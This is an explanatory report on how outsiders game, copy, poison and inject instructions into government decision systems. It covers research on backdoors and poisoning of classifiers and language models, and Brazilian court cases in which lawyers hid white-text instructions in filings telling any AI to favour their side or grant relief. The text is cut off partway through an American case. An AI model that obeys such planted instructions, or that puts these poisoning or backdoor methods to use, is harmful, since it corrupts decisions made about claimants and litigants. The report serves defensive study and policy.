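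Finding the best classifier is harder when applicants can change many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change is the value of the applicant's new features minus the value of the old ones, as with buying books or certificates. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was rather inaccurate.

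For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to classifiers that are only locally optimal (roughly, ones that no small adjustment would improve). These are worst-case results, and a short benefit form may be much easier. An agency's bigger problem is probably not knowing what gaming costs its applicants.

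### Who can afford to game

Engstrom and colleagues devote a chapter of *Government by Algorithm* to gaming. Steering patent applications is an old practice, but the patent office's use of machine learning to classify applications and search for earlier inventions creates a newer risk. An applicant could add noise to an application's images so that the software sends it to a more lenient unit. The chapter's other main example is a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tool that reads investment firms' disclosure forms and predicts which brokers are likely to break the rules. A firm that knew how the tool worked could include or omit key phrases to keep it from flagging the firm's staff. Both attacks are hypothetical, and the chapter documents no case of either.

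Engstrom and colleagues worry most that richer parties will be better at gaming these systems. A large financial firm can employ computer scientists to reverse-engineer the SEC's model, while a small one can't, so enforcement may fall on small firms because they are easier to catch. Contractors could make this worse. The company that supplied the patent office's classification tool also sells services to patent applicants and advertises its experience with the office. Engstrom and colleagues fear that people who believe the system favours those who can afford to game it will stop supporting any government use of such tools.

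Gaming may sometimes help poorer people. Some scholars think, for example, that lax tax enforcement in the cash economy redistributes income in a desirable way. The training grant example suggests that this is unlikely to be typical, because the people who find gaming easiest do it most, and having money usually makes it easier.

Engstrom and colleagues list several remedies:

- make the model more complex, change it periodically or add randomness
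- rely on traits that people can't readily change
- train the model against simulated attackers
- punish people who break disclosure rules, as the patent office already does

The technical remedies make a model harder to understand for honest people as well as for those trying to game it. Punishment works only if the agency detects the violation, and detection can be expensive. Relying on fixed traits ignores people's efforts to change. If a parole model used only age and past convictions, nobody could game it, but a prisoner who found work and left a gang would get no credit.

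They conclude that agencies must sometimes tolerate gaming to make a system more transparent or effective. In other cases, they say, an agency should not build an algorithm, especially if the likely result is an expensive arms race that improves neither the decisions nor public confidence.

An agency that scraps its model in favour of human judgement will still face gaming, although officials are less consistent than software and sometimes notice when an applicant is pretending. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that human officials also judge people by proxies, meaning observable facts that stand in for what the official wants to know. The only real alternative to using proxies is to treat everyone in a pool alike, as the American diversity visa lottery does for applicants from the same country.

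### What a refusal letter gives away

Many agencies respond to gaming by keeping their models secret, but the law generally requires officials to explain why they refused someone a benefit. Miller argues in *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection* that this duty makes public bodies particularly vulnerable to model extraction. She calls every letter that explains why the agency flagged a claim "a free data point" for an attacker building a copy of the model.

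An attacker can learn more from a decision letter that gives reasons than from a bare refusal. In the toy claim model described earlier, an attacker who saw only decisions needed about 21 claims to make a working copy. If the agency refuses the flagged claim for £1,500, with a recently changed bank account and two other claims at the same address, and gives no reason, the attacker learns only that this combination failed. If the agency gives the bank account as its main reason, the attacker knows what to change next.

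If the agency printed the score of 0.8 and the contribution of each field (1.2 for the account, 1.0 for the other claims and 0.6 for the amount), the recipient could work out the entire model from a single letter. Dividing each contribution by the value of its field gives the weights 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the total of the contributions, 2.8, from the score gives the constant, −2.

Miller's evidence supports part of her argument. Fraud investigators told her that criminal networks send in hundreds of scripted applications, adjust them when one approach fails, and move to call centres when online claims stop working. She expects AI to shorten this process from weeks to hours. But she cites no case of a network using refusal letters to work out how a model makes decisions, so that danger is plausible rather than documented. She proposes only that agencies check how much their notices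 reveal about the features that triggered a flag, and look for ways to satisfy due process without showing fraudsters how to avoid detection.

Cofone and Strandburg think that officials and companies claim the need for secrecy far too readily. They argue that publishing something about a model can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold:

- The model relies on proxies that are only loosely connected to what the decision is about.
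- The published information concerns features that people are able to change.
- Changing those features, in whatever combination is needed, costs less than a better decision is worth.
- The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

Many features fail at least one of these tests. A drug smuggler who learns that police look for last-minute plane tickets bought with cash could book early with a credit card. But paying cash at the last minute leaves less of a trail, so the smuggler might lose more by changing than by risking a search. Other features, such as height, can't be changed.

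Cofone and Strandburg also distrust the motives for secrecy, since an official who warns about gaming may be protecting a biased or badly designed model from criticism. They would rather agencies find better proxies, which both improve decisions and make gaming harder.

Two of their supporting arguments look weak for benefit claims. They expect false information to be a minor problem because decision makers can get data from third parties, but DWP relies on claimants to report much of their own situation. They also expect complexity to protect a model, because an applicant would have to work out how to change many features together. That would stop someone working by hand, but the attacks on loan data described earlier used a program to coordinate the changes, and they worked on thousands of loans.

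Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different attacker in mind. Cofone and Strandburg are mostly right about an individual claimant, who can't make enough attempts to learn the model, while Miller describes an organised group that can keep trying.

Secrecy works poorly against that group too. Hardt and colleagues say it "is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of guidelines for catching drug couriers on American highways, which told officers to look for a single key on the keyring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A drug ring that learns the list can tidy its cars, or even pay a petrol station to give free air fresheners to innocent drivers. A large ring can also avoid the roads where police often stop cars, because its drivers have met the police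 there before. Ordinary travellers don't know which roads those are, so secrecy can leave them less informed than the criminals it is aimed at.

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that whether models should be secret depends on how a society ranks four things that gaming affects: people's control over how others judge them, the accuracy of decisions, fairness between groups, and the effort wasted on moves and countermoves. They find that American law makes these choices inconsistently and implicitly. Police must explain the grounds for every arrest and most searches, so they can't keep their list of suspicious signs entirely secret. They can respond to gaming with sniffer dogs instead, because many drugs smell even when the car shows no other suspicious signs.

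The Internal Revenue Service, by contrast, keeps secret both the formula that helps it choose tax returns to audit and the scores the formula produces. Cofone and Strandburg report that judges have accepted the agency's argument that people who knew their scores could learn to lower them.

### A secret model in a Dutch court

A Dutch court was less accommodating. The Netherlands used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to link records from different public bodies and pick out people and companies to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. The government announced each project in its official gazette but had no duty to tell the people it had flagged. Several civil rights organisations and two individuals sued.

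The government told the court that SyRI merely compared existing files using a simple decision tree and did not learn from data. It refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, saying that citizens could then adjust their conduct. The Hague District Court (2020) said it therefore could not check whether the government's description was correct.

The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. It still struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal.

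The fear of gaming had some basis. In 2005, a Dutch project that preceded SyRI compared benefit claimants' water consumption with their stated living arrangements. Very low consumption might mean that nobody lives at an address, but a claimant who knew about the check could run the tap. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* points out that low consumption can also mean that someone collects rainwater, lives frugally or has a broken meter. Keeping such an indicator secret makes it harder to game, but it also prevents the person with the broken meter from explaining the mistake. AlgorithmWatch adds that many of the factors in SyRI's models were already known or easy to guess, in which case the government gained little by keeping them secret.

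The judgment does not establish a general duty to publish fraud models. It rests on the right to private life, and the government had withheld verifiable information from the court as well as from the public. The judgment leaves uncertain whether confidential inspection by a judge or an independent auditor would have satisfied the court. In 2018, the Dutch political party D66 had drafted a motion asking for a technical audit if publication was impossible, but dropped the idea after the responsible minister warned that offenders could adapt. DWP's confidential briefing of the IMA was a step towards confidential inspection, but the public has to trust whoever does the checking.

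An agency does not necessarily avoid the conflict by explaining its final decisions but keeping secret how it selects people for investigation, even if a human official makes those decisions. SyRI's selection method was secret, and a flag did not itself stop anyone's benefit. The court nevertheless found that being flagged had a significant effect on a person's private life.

### What an agency can safely publish

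An agency can almost always publish what its model predicts. No applicant can change that choice, and the public can object to it, for example if a parole model predicts any rearrest instead of violent crime. The agency can also describe where its data comes from. Individuals can usually see the data held about them once the agency has confirmed their identity, and they are often the best people to spot errors.

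Cofone and Strandburg would also let agencies publish training data where privacy allows. Publishing the training data for fraud models seems unwise, because attackers could use it to train a substitute model. A description of the data gives the public much of the benefit with far less risk.

It is harder to decide whether to disclose a list of features. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks disclose which features they use but not the exact weights. This is fairly safe for facts that are hard to change or obviously relevant, such as income that an employer has confirmed. It is riskier for unexpected signals that take no effort to change, such as the time of day when somebody files a claim, because an organised group can change them once it learns about them.

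The most useful information for an attacker is the exact weights, thresholds and individual scores, and when and where checks happen. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that open technical details may suit systems that allocate welfare benefits but could undermine enforcement tools. A model that looks for fraud in benefit claims belongs to both categories. An agency can resolve this by publishing the full rules on who is entitled to a benefit while withholding the details of how it chooses which claims to check.

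A refusal letter can follow the same division. It can state which fact the agency did not accept, what evidence would change the decision and how to appeal, without mentioning a score. An honest claimant needs this information, while a fraudster gains little from learning that the agency wants proof of a job that doesn't exist. But this works only if an official refused the claim because of the evidence. If the score alone caused the refusal, the agency can't explain its decision truthfully while keeping the model's workings secret.

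## How can an attacker corrupt the data a government system learns from?

Outsiders can influence a model even when the agency keeps its weights secret, because the model learns from claims and returns that outsiders submitted. An attacker who poisons the data adds or alters records, waits for the agency to train on them, and benefits from the new model's mistakes.

Poisoning is a two-level problem, because the attacker has to predict how the agency's training will respond. Let D be the honest training data, P the poisoned records and θ the model's weights. Training produces

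θ(P) = the θ that minimises the total error on D and P together,

and the attacker chooses P to maximise A(θ(P)), where A measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. A could be the model's error rate on all new cases, or the chance that it clears one particular claim. An exact solution is slow to find, since every change to P means training the model again.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found an efficient way to poison the training data of a type of classifier that separates two categories with the widest possible gap. They calculated how the boundary shifts when one training record changes slightly, and used the resulting gradient to choose each change. They gave a picture of a handwritten digit the wrong label and altered it step by step to increase the classifier's errors. In a training set of 100 images, that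 one picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

The attack assumed full knowledge of the training data, and one record in 100 is far more than any claimant contributes to a national database. But Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't get into an existing database may still be able to supply new data. Anyone who submits a form to an agency is in that position.

### General damage, one wrong answer, or a hidden trigger

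Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is the easiest kind to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested classifiers on pictures of digits after flipping some of the training labels. With 20% flipped, logistic regression lost about seven percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. An agency would probably notice a seven-point drop, and an attacker would need to control a fifth of its data to cause one.

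Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer in a chosen case and leaves its other answers alone. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested the simplest version on 30 public datasets, using at most 2,400 labelled records at a time. He picked a case that the model classified correctly, replaced one training record with an exact but wrongly labelled copy of that case, and retrained the model. This flipped the answer in 98.7% of cases for random forests, 52% for CatBoost (another decision-tree method) and 1.8% for logistic regression. Correctly labelled copies flipped no answers in any of the three.

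The random forest therefore resisted random errors best and the targeted copy worst, probably because of its structure. Each tree usually learns from a random sample that includes any given record about 63% of the time, and it keeps splitting the records until every final group has a single label. A tree trained on the false copy gives the matching case the same false label, so about 63% of the trees, a majority, vote for the wrong answer. A random error elsewhere in the data affects only the small group it falls in. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the records, so a single false record barely changes its predictions, but many errors together have a larger effect.

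A backdoor is a behaviour, planted by poisoning the training data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The model misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 87% to 90%, depending on the sticker's design, compared with 90% for a clean model. The researchers then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

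An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor because the test cases don't contain the trigger. If a model is right in a share a of normal cases and a share b of triggered ones, and a share q of the test cases contain the trigger, the test measures

(1 − q)a + qb.

If no test case contains the trigger, how the model handles the trigger has no effect on measured accuracy. Even if one test case in 10,000 did and the model got it wrong, measured accuracy would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points. The agency would have to know the trigger to test for it.

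Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the model or the rest of the training data. They attacked face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 pictures. Five poisoned pictures were enough to make a system identify images similar to a chosen one as a particular person. About 50 were enough to make a more general trigger, such as a pair of reading glasses that anyone could wear, work more than 90% of the time.

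### Claims that nobody checked

In these experiments the attacker wrote the false labels. An outsider can't write labels in an agency's database, but the agency may mislabel a fraudulent claim itself. It usually learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. If it pays the rest and later treats them as legitimate, every fraud it missed becomes a training example of an honest claim.

A hypothetical agency flags any pattern of claims with a recorded fraud rate above 5%. Its records include 1,000 past claims that share a pattern, such as a new address combined with a new bank account. Of these, 80 were fraudulent, a rate of 8%, so the agency flags the pattern. A fraud group then gets 700 more claims of this kind paid without challenge, and the agency records them as honest. The recorded rate falls to 80 out of 1,700, or 4.7%, and the next version of the model does not flag the pattern.

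If all 700 were fraudulent, the true rate has risen to 780 out of 1,700, or 46%. The error also sustains itself, because the agency stops investigating the pattern once it stops flagging it. The agency would probably record another 1,000 claims as honest too, and the recorded rate would then be 3%, without any further effort by the group.

Researchers usually treat poisoned records as a cost to the attacker, but here the attacker receives an advance for each one. Advances from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) average about £570, so 700 of that size would bring in roughly £400,000.

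The group's main difficulty is that the agency already flags this pattern, so investigators ought to look at the 700 claims. But an agency that flags more claims than it can investigate may pay some of them unchecked. The group can also submit its claims before the model exists. Miller imagines a network that learns that a state unemployment agency will train a new model on two years of past claims, and spends those two years filing fraudulent claims that look routine.

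The third way is to submit honest claims. Lohn calls this creating "false precedent" and gives the example of a malware author who first releases harmless code with similar characteristics, so that antivirus software learns to trust it. Investigating these records wouldn't help, because their labels are correct. Finding 700 people who are entitled to a benefit and willing to take part would be hard, but a large firm could file hundreds of accurate routine returns before filing a false one.

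*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identified the broader weakness that attackers can poison any classifier its owner retrains on data collected during use. The risk is greater when people label little or none of that data by hand. An agency can reduce the problem by recording unchecked claims as "unknown" instead of "honest". In the example, dropping the 700 unchecked claims restores the rate to 8%. But the model would then learn only from the kinds of claim that investigators already suspect, unless the agency also checks some claims at random.

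### How many records it takes

The attacker needs to add 600 claims to bring the pattern's fraud rate down to 5%. With ten times as much history (10,000 claims, 800 of them fraudulent), the attacker would need to add 6,000. Poisoning a common pattern therefore takes many added claims, and the number rises with the amount of data.

An attacker needs far fewer records to corrupt what a model learns about a rare pattern. If no past claim combines a certain postcode, filing date and employer type, a few dozen paid claims with that combination may be all the evidence the model has about it. Backdoors rely on this too, since a good trigger almost never occurs by chance.

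In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) tested backdoors on the kind of tabular data that agencies use. They calculated one set of changes that could be applied to any record, made it to a small share of the training records, and gave those records the label they wanted. Poisoning 1% of the records produced a success rate above 90% in most tests and hardly changed accuracy on clean records. In a census dataset of about 32,600 people, 24% of them high earners, a widely used decision-tree model, XGBoost, classified 98.5% of the altered records as high earners.

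In the card fraud data, XGBoost classified 99.87% of payments with the trigger as honest, but 99.8% of the payments in that dataset are honest anyway. Tajalli and colleagues measure success as the share of altered records that get the desired label, including those that would have received it without the trigger. The figure is therefore little evidence that a fraudster could hide. The result in the opposite direction is convincing, because the model classified 99.93% of altered payments as fraudulent. An attacker could use that to get honest people investigated.

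The attacker in these tests could read all the training data and rewrite both the fields and the labels, which nobody outside an agency could normally do. One percent may also be a lot of claims, about 14,000 if DWP trained a model on one year's advances. An organised group might submit that many, but each one would have to contain the trigger and be paid.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They planted training documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much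 clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Few agencies train a language model from scratch, but some may train an existing one further on their own files, which is called fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

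Researchers planted a backdoor in a model while it was learning from raw text, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made a model summarise one company's filings too favourably might need more poisoned documents.

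False training data can make a language model spread misinformation without any trigger. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which New York University researchers replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which another AI model wrote for US$5. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content but did as well as a clean one on the standard tests for medical language models.

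Miller cites a study with the same figure of 0.001%, probably this one, as evidence that poisoning threatens fraud detection, but the study is weak support for that claim. A language model learns about a narrow topic from the few documents that mention it, so a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of its training data on vaccines. A fraud model with a few dozen fields has fewer narrow areas where a few records can have that much influence. Its designers also choose which fields to include. Miller suggests that a sequence of digits in a phone number could serve as a trigger, but a model that doesn't receive phone numbers can't learn it.

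In agency models too, a targeted attack can leave accuracy test results unchanged, and a single record can change the answer some common model types give. The figure of 250 documents and the percentages from image datasets do not apply to these models. The number of records an attacker needs depends on how common the pattern is, how finely the model divides its data and who writes the labels.

### Suppliers, insiders and reference collections

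An agency that buys a model also inherits any tampering its supplier did to the training data. Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who downloads a backdoored model for reading American road signs and retrains part of it on Swedish ones. The retrained model was right on 74.9% of normal signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model built from a clean original scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it, and a customer who compared the two models only on normal signs would have chosen the backdoored one because it was slightly more accurate.

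A purchased dataset carries a similar risk even if the agency trains the model itself. Tajalli and colleagues prepared poisoned data without knowing which model the victim would use. Their attack worked on XGBoost and on Vertex AI, a Google service that automatically builds models from a customer's data.

Insiders have the best access to training data. Chen and colleagues note that one dishonest member of a data-collection team could slip in a few dozen poisoned pictures. Similarly, a caseworker who records outcomes in a benefits office could mark a friend's past fraud as legitimate without changing any code.

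Alparslan's main experiment tests tabular foundation models, a newer kind of software that makes an insider's task easier. Each time such a model makes a prediction, it reads a table of labelled past cases and infers the new case's answer from them. It isn't trained on the agency's records. One false copy flipped 53% of correct answers in one such model, TabICL, and 65% in another, TabPFN. Three copies flipped 94% and 97%. The models' ability to rank the other cases changed by no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

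If the model reads a live database each time it makes a decision, an official who records outcomes could apply for a benefit, add a copy of the application marked "approved", wait for the decision and then delete the copy. If the model learns only during training, the false record would have to stay in the data until the next training run, and an archived copy of that data might preserve the evidence.

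Many language-model tools have a similar weakness. They search a reference collection, such as guidance, past decisions or case files, and answer from the passages that best match the question. Someone who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers without changing the model. The attacker writes a passage that closely resembles the expected question and includes a false answer, such as an invented precedent. The passage can be an ordinary-looking statement of fact, unlike the hidden instructions that the next section describes. It takes effect as soon as the search tool indexes it.

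Alparslan points out that a retrieval system for tabular data would always select an exact copy of the new case, because nothing could match the case better. The system would also retrieve the most similar genuine cases, which might outweigh the copy, and he did not measure how often the copy would change the answer. In his main experiment, a single false copy never succeeded when the table already held a genuine duplicate with the right label.

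### Protecting the data

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from. For a claim, it would include who submitted it, who recorded the outcome, and whether anybody checked the claim or the agency merely paid it. If investigators uncover a fraud group, the agency can find the group's claims, correct the labels and retrain the model. But provenance can't show that a claim submitted through the proper channel is false, so it mostly helps after somebody has discovered the fraud by other means.

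Tracking provenance works better against insiders. Alparslan recommends limiting who can write to the data and logging the records behind each prediction, so that deleting a false record doesn't erase the evidence. He also tested a check that looks for exact duplicates of each new case before making a prediction. It caught every poisoned record and raised a false alarm in 2% of clean cases, but it would miss a copy with one field slightly changed.

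An agency can also limit how much any one source influences the model. Suppose the 700 claims in the earlier example came from 20 addresses, and the agency counted at most ten claims from each. Only 200 would count, the recorded fraud rate would be 80 out of 1,200, or 6.7%, and the agency would still flag the pattern. If the group had used 700 unrelated addresses, the limit would not exclude any of its claims.

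Another way to limit influence is to choose a model that depends little on any single record, but this can reduce accuracy. In Alparslan's tests, logistic regression almost always resisted the false copy. However, it scored 0.885 for ranking ability on clean data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two tabular foundation models scored about 0.96.

Software can also search the data for labels that look wrong. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on an attack that changes only the labels. Flipping 1,500 labels (3%) in a set of 50,000 small pictures created a backdoor that worked 99.7% of the time. One check treats a picture's label as suspicious if most of the pictures it most resembles have a different label. When the check measured similarity with a model trained on the poisoned labels, it ranked bad labels above good ones only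 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 97% with a model that had never seen the labels.

The attack had presumably trained the first model to treat the mislabelled pictures as similar to those in their false category. An agency should therefore judge how similar two claims are from their contents, without using a model trained on the outcomes the agency wants to check.

Removing suspicious records can also remove good ones. In a test where the attacker wanted the model to mistake trucks for deer, SPECTRE, the defence that the attack's inventors recommended, stopped the backdoor but deleted 20% of the pictures in every category. A simpler method from Dey and Islam, which compares each picture with the average of each category, deleted 6% and gave better protection and higher accuracy. When the two categories looked alike, such as dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack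 survived. Benefit fraud probably resembles this harder case, because fraudsters try to make their claims look honest. An attacker who knew about the simpler method could also choose labels that it would miss.

The neighbour check could make matters worse for an agency because fraud is rare. In the invented pattern, about 95% of the claims have the label "honest" after the attack. If the claims otherwise look alike, a correctly labelled fraud will have about 19 "honest" claims among its 20 nearest neighbours. The check would then delete most of the 80 known frauds and keep the 700 false records. The pictures didn't have this problem because all ten categories were the same size.

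Defences that look for backdoors in tabular data have done badly so far. Tajalli and colleagues tried four standard defences against their attack. Two never detected it, and the other two failed in more than three quarters of cases.

An agency can test a new model against a held-out clean sample, a set of cases that somebody has checked properly and kept out of training. The test can reveal general damage to the model and fraud patterns it has wrongly learned to treat as honest, but it will miss a backdoor unless the sample happens to include the trigger. The sample may also be too small to cover a rare pattern. If 1,700 poisoned and genuine claims share a pattern in a year with 1.4 million claims, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them. The agency would have to draw extra cases from patterns whose recorded fraud rate has recently fallen.

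### Has anyone poisoned a public system?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a poisoning attack on a government decision system. Even Miller, who takes the threat seriously, presents her examples of poisoning and backdoors as hypothetical. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, similarly describes how attackers might reverse the labels on past loans to make a credit model approve risky borrowers. Its most striking measured result comes from forecasts of stock prices and futures returns, where flipping 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%.

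The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. A successful attack would leave ordinary-looking claims that the agency paid and never questioned. Miller says most government agencies don't test for backdoors, so they would be unlikely to find one.

An agency's data may also be poisoned without anyone intending to corrupt the model. A fraud group that gets hundreds of similar claims paid will lower the recorded fraud rate for that pattern, even if it only wants the money. An agency that discovered the false records might never learn whether anyone had planned their effect on the model, but it would have to correct the labels and retrain the model either way.

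## What happens when a filed document carries instructions for the machine that reads it?

An outsider can also influence a language model by placing instructions in a document the model will read. This is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require corrupting the data the model learned from. In 2026, Brazilian courts found dozens of examples hidden in petitions and appeals.

### One stream of text

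When a court employee asks a language model to summarise a petition, the software sends the model at least three pieces of text: a system prompt, in which the developer describes the tool's job and limits; the employee's request; and the petition. The software joins them into a single sequence, and the model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

Markers in the sequence show where each piece begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a document. But this is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in the petition can still affect the answer in the same way as one in the employee's request. A paper in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), the proceedings of a Brazilian law conference, describes the separation between instructions and data as a convention, because it depends on markers that a knowledgeable attacker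 can forge.

The toy claim model described earlier doesn't have this weakness because it receives only three numbers, and a claimant can't put instructions in them. A language model can follow requests written in ordinary language, which makes it useful but also makes it vulnerable to instructions in a filed document.

The attacker doesn't need access to the tool, since court staff will feed the document to it. According to the CONPEDI paper, lawyers use the same property of language models legitimately when they give their own AI tools background and directions. Prompt injection differs because the attacker tries to redirect somebody else's tool.

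### The page and the file

A person who opens a PDF sees the page as displayed, but most AI systems extract the characters stored in the file and largely ignore their colour, size and position (Sagin, *Quando a petição vira armadilha*). White text on a white page is therefore invisible to a judge but reaches the model as ordinary words. A file can also contain comments and metadata that few readers open.

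Melo & Alcântara's *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (2026), a law firm's paper, notes that extraction mixes visible and hidden text, so the model's input doesn't show which words were hidden from human readers. The firm adds that whoever writes the document controls everything in the file, while the judge and the opposing lawyers normally have neither the tools nor any duty to inspect more than the visible page.

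Software that reads a picture of the page, as a scanner's text recognition does, would miss text that is truly invisible. Sagin says few court systems work this way when the file already contains text. He also reports that a court in the state of Rondônia recommended in 2025 that staff convert documents to plain text. Anyone who read the converted version would see the hidden words, but the conversion would also discard the colours and font sizes that let software detect that someone had hidden them.

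### The first fines in Brazil

On 5 May 2026, CIJMG, a research centre attached to the Minas Gerais courts, warned judges in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) about instructions hidden in filed documents. One week later, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, issued what Sagin calls the first public ruling in Brazil to punish lawyers for using such instructions.

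The case was an ordinary employment claim worth about R$842,500. The petition contained an instruction in white text for any AI to contest the claim superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. The wording suggests that the main target was the employer's lawyers, who might have used AI to draft a defence. The judge thought the instruction could also have distorted a draft ruling. The employer never filed a defence for the instruction to weaken.

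The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250. Brazilian procedural law normally leaves it to lawyers' professional body to punish them, but the judge held that this protection does not extend to sabotaging the court. The judge also treated the offence as complete once the lawyer files the document, whether or not any software follows its instructions.

The lawyers said publicly that they disagreed with the fine and had wanted to "protect the client from the AI itself" (Tavares, 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*). That explanation is hard to reconcile with an instruction that asked for a weak defence from the other side.

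Accounts differ on how the court found the text. The CONPEDI paper, which cites the ruling, says the text was discovered when the court processed the petition with Galileu, a generative AI tool developed by Brazil's labour courts. Sagin writes that the judge noticed irregularities in the document. Both could be true, since the court changed the colour of the text to confirm its contents.

In São Paulo, a lawyer filed a petition against a bank in 2025. It contained a hidden paragraph with instructions for any AI agent to grant free legal aid, grant any urgent order the petition requested, and summon the defendant. The judge did not ask for an explanation until 19 May 2026, between four and sixteen months after the filing. The court told Tavares that it found the paragraph through supervised use of its own AI tools. The lawyer's firm said that many people work on its filings and that it was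 investigating where the text came from.

The Minas Gerais warning, dated two weeks before the São Paulo judge's order, quotes exactly the same paragraph as an example. So someone outside that court had probably already seen the wording, in this petition or another one. If it was in another petition, lawyers may have been copying the text from one another.

In Ibirité, a town in Minas Gerais, an appeal against Banco BMG carried a hidden instruction on all 20 pages for the "chat" to favour the claimant in any summary. The bank's law firm found and reported it, and on 29 May the judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100.

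More cases followed in the next two months. In June, the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer as a precaution while it investigated hidden commands in a petition, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026). In July, a labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt, according to a machine-written OECD incident summary, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

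### From the Superior Court to the Supreme Court

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional questions, opened an internal inquiry on 20 May into attempts by lawyers and law firms to manipulate its systems. By November it had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026). One petition in a murder case included a request that any AI reading it interpret it in a way that accepted the defence's arguments.

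The Supreme Court's first such case became public in September. The lawyer represented a Black public servant who had lost her post in a dispute over how racal quotas applied to a vacancy. He had hidden the same passage of more than 400 words in two places in a filing, under a heading about strong arguments for granting the appeal. On 25 September, Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him R$3,242, twice the monthly minimum wage (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*).

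This lawyer admitted what he had done. He said that his client knew nothing about the text and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his argument. His passage was also unusual because it read much like a normal legal argument, setting out the case for his side and suggesting an outcome. A filter that looked only for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" might have missed it.

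The court's technology office had alerted Zanin. It used a tool built to detect malicious interference, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). Zanin said he doesn't use AI in his own analysis of cases.

On 30 September, Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a filing that contained a hidden line telling an AI to refuse all GPT commands. The lawyer represented a defendant in a case over the attacks on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. A tool that obeyed the line would presumably have stopped working on the document, which wouldn't obviously have helped the client. The lawyer said a colleague had written the filing and he had only submitted it, according to Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. He has since appealed.

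Some lawyers who sign these documents may not know what is in them. Invisible text carries over when one lawyer reuses another's template, and the São Paulo firm gave a similar account. The Minas Gerais centre sensibly suggests that judges ask a party whether a filing contains a hidden prompt before imposing a fine.

By early November, courts had identified 83 cases, according to the television programme *Fantástico*. RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) repeats this count, which covers state courts, the Superior Court of Justice and the Supreme Court. It may overlap with the 40 filings that the Superior Court of Justice found.

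### "Auditing" a court in Connecticut

The clearest American example is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In late July 2026, he submitted filings with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model to agree with the filing and to treat a court clerk's earlier ruling as an error that needed correcting.

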